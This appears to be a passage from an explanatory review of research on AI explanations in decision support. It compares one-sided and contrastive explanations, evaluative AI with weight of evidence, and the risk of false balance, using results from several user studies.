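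The weight $w_c$ reflects how much the criterion mattered to the expert. A positive difference favours the AI's exercise and a negative one favours the alternative. Criteria on which the two exercises are equal are left out, so the text focuses on what the user may have overlooked. A one-sided explanation would list every reason for pilates, including that people can do it indoors, even though Natalie's user already knows that this is no argument against resistance training.

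Participants first made 5 decisions alone, then 14 with their assigned kind of help, then 5 more alone. The AI was simulated and right on 10 of the 14. The figures in the table are averages adjusted for how well people did at the start:

| | Accuracy with help | Overreliance | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | About 30% | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
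| Contrastive, with predicted answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrastive, with the user's own first answer | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who had seen contrastive explanations with a predicted answer later scored significantly higher on their own than people who had seen one-sided explanations (p = .02). The gap was 8 percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. Neither accuracy nor overreliance differed significantly during the 14 assisted decisions. All groups with AI help would have done better by copying the AI, which was right 71% of the time.

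Predicting the user's answer may not be essential. Another group saw contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise and scored 41% afterwards, which was not significantly different from 47% after correction (p = .09). Contrasts with people's actual first answers did not teach significantly more than one-sided explanations. People also disliked having the AI criticise an answer they had already given, and felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the contrast before deciding.

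The experiment was a poor test of whether contrasts help people catch mistakes. Whenever the AI was wrong, both exercises in the comparison were wrong, so even a participant who weighed them carefully could not find the right answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest this may be why overreliance didn't fall, and propose testing cases in which the alternative is better than the AI's choice. In practice, the most common human answer will often be right when the AI is wrong, but a text written to defend the AI's answer could then persuade people to reject the right answer.

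The learning result is better evidence, although it has limits too. Participants took the final test immediately, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. The comparison with people who had no AI is less reliable than the one between explanations, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI help but not from the group without it. The study also had no group that saw AI recommendations without explanations, which would have shown how much people learn from recommendations alone.

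A hospital's choice depends partly on whether its doctors will sometimes have to work without the system. If they will, an explanation that improves their later judgment is worth having even if it leaves their current accuracy unchanged. As in the Social Security experiment, people's impressions did not reliably indicate this benefit, since how competent participants felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

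### Evidence for and against each answer

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects to contrastive explanations because they still justify the AI's choice. He imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who help you make decisions. Bluster always tells you which decision is right and justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Miller wants decision-support systems to behave like Prudence and calls this approach evaluative AI.

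His main arguments are that a recommendation can make people fixate on one answer and look only for evidence that supports it, and that it doesn't suit the way experts work. He cites research by Klein and colleagues, who found that experts use intuition to narrow the field to a few likely options and then look for evidence on each. A doctor who suspects type 2 needs to know how well it fits the image, but a rationale for type 3 makes her evaluate the AI's reasoning instead.

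Miller reports that all but three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Prudence. However, they were choosing between imaginary friends and had no real decision to make. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, points out that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer simple recommendations. Miller recommends evaluative AI only for medium- or high-stakes decisions, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options.

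#### Weighing the evidence for house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system with a measure called weight of evidence. For a possible answer $h$ and a feature $x$ of the case, the weight is:

$$\text{weight of evidence} = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose 60% of type 3 tumours have a ragged edge, but only 20% of other tumours do. The ratio is 3, and its logarithm gives a weight of about 1.1, so a ragged edge counts as evidence for type 3. If 30% of type 3 tumours and 60% of others have an even colour, the weight is about -0.7, so an even colour counts against type 3. If the two features are independent within each group, their weights can be added, and the total of 0.4 slightly favours type 3. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that uses the same measure to show evidence for and against different skin cancer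 diagnoses.

In the main experiment by Le and colleagues, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw a classifier's prediction and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for all three price ranges, without the prediction. The researchers chose houses so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

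| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all price ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Sensitivity | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

The second and third groups didn't see the prediction, so their overreliance and underreliance only measure how often their answers happened to match it. The sensitivity figures, calculated from these averages, suggest that seeing the evidence for all price ranges helped people tell the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than only making them less likely to agree with it.

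The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower scores are better. People who saw the evidence for all price ranges scored significantly better than both other groups. But part of the improvement may have come from lower confidence in wrong answers rather than more right answers. Someone who reported 50% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.25, better than the average in any group.

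Reading more evidence didn't take significantly longer. In a second experiment, 95 new participants explained their choices in writing. Those who saw the evidence for all price ranges referred to it more often than the other groups did. Some noticed when the evidence for two ranges was about equally strong, which a single recommendation would not have shown.

#### Later tests

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions from evaluative AI. Participants paid only limited attention to the evidence, and their thinking seemed similar to that of people using a conventional AI system.

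*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested the approach with outputs GPT-4 had produced in advance. The 290 participants judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. GPT-4's answers were right 70% of the time. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw GPT-4's recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore evidence but saw no recommendation.

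Accuracy, again measured with Brier scores, did not differ significantly between the groups. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision (about 74 cases an hour), compared with 28.9 seconds (about 125 an hour) for people who saw only a recommendation. The house-price experiment may have hidden a similar difference in speed because all its participants had to divide 100 points among three price ranges, which takes time with any display.

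Benk and Miller also used signal detection theory, but they measured how readily people said that a theme was present, rather than how readily they accepted the AI's answer. All three groups that received recommendations needed significantly less evidence to say a theme was present than people without AI. The group that had AI support but no recommendation did not differ significantly from people without AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because accuracy figures don't reveal it. In a criminal investigation, for example, it could lead to more false accusations even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

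Whether the shift is harmful depends on where people start. Without AI, participants were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with an estimated bias of 1.16, where zero is neutral. Recommendations lowered this by between 0.19 and 0.34, so people became somewhat less one-sided. Exploring evidence without a recommendation lowered the bias by 0.09 and a recommendation alone lowered it by 0.19, but with standard errors of 0.06, the difference between the two designs could be due to chance. Benk and Miller also claim that experts are just as susceptible, but they base this on differences in task knowledge among lay participants.

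### False balance

If the AI is usually right, the case against its answer is usually a case for a wrong one. Presenting both sides as equals then creates false balance, in which two answers look about equally likely although one is much more probable. The film review experiment shows how the cost grows with the AI's accuracy. If high-agreement peers always had the same effects on overreliance and underreliance, overall accuracy would change as follows:

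| Share of cases in which the AI is right | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | +2.9 points |
| 66% | None |
| 75% | -1.6 points |
| 95% | -5.2 points |

The house-price results have a similar limit. Even if everyone who avoided the classifier's wrong answer had picked the right price range, showing people a recommendation would lead to more right answers than showing them evidence for all ranges once the classifier was right more than about 76% of the time. An experiment in which half of the predictions are wrong therefore favours evaluative AI.

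False balance becomes more likely when developers can produce a counterargument for any answer. Reingold and colleagues describe doing this by retraining a model with the case labelled the opposite way. With a small training set, the retrained models gave the opposite answer for 91% of hotel reviews and were still 84% accurate overall. When two independently trained models disagree, a user may have some reason to doubt the answer. But if developers produce a dissent for almost every answer, the dissents don't help the user choose which answers to check.

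Showing how strong the evidence is on each side should reduce false balance, because a doctor can see that five strong signs point to type 3 and only one weak sign points to type 2. But the strengths can be wrong too. For one house in the experiments by Le and colleagues, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and strong evidence counted against a high price. In the written experiment, everyone who saw the evidence for all price ranges chose medium, but the actual price was high.

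Buçinca and colleagues report that arguments for both answers also reduced overreliance in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, but the AI there was right only 78% of the time. For more accurate systems, it may be better to show a second opinion only when the AI's confidence is low, as Lu and colleagues suggest. Buçinca and colleagues recommend contrastive explanations when the AI is confident. The two proposals are compatible, because a second opinion gives people a reason to doubt the AI and a contrastive explanation gives them a reason to follow it. Both depend on confidence scores that are lower when the AI is wrong, and neither group has tested its proposal.
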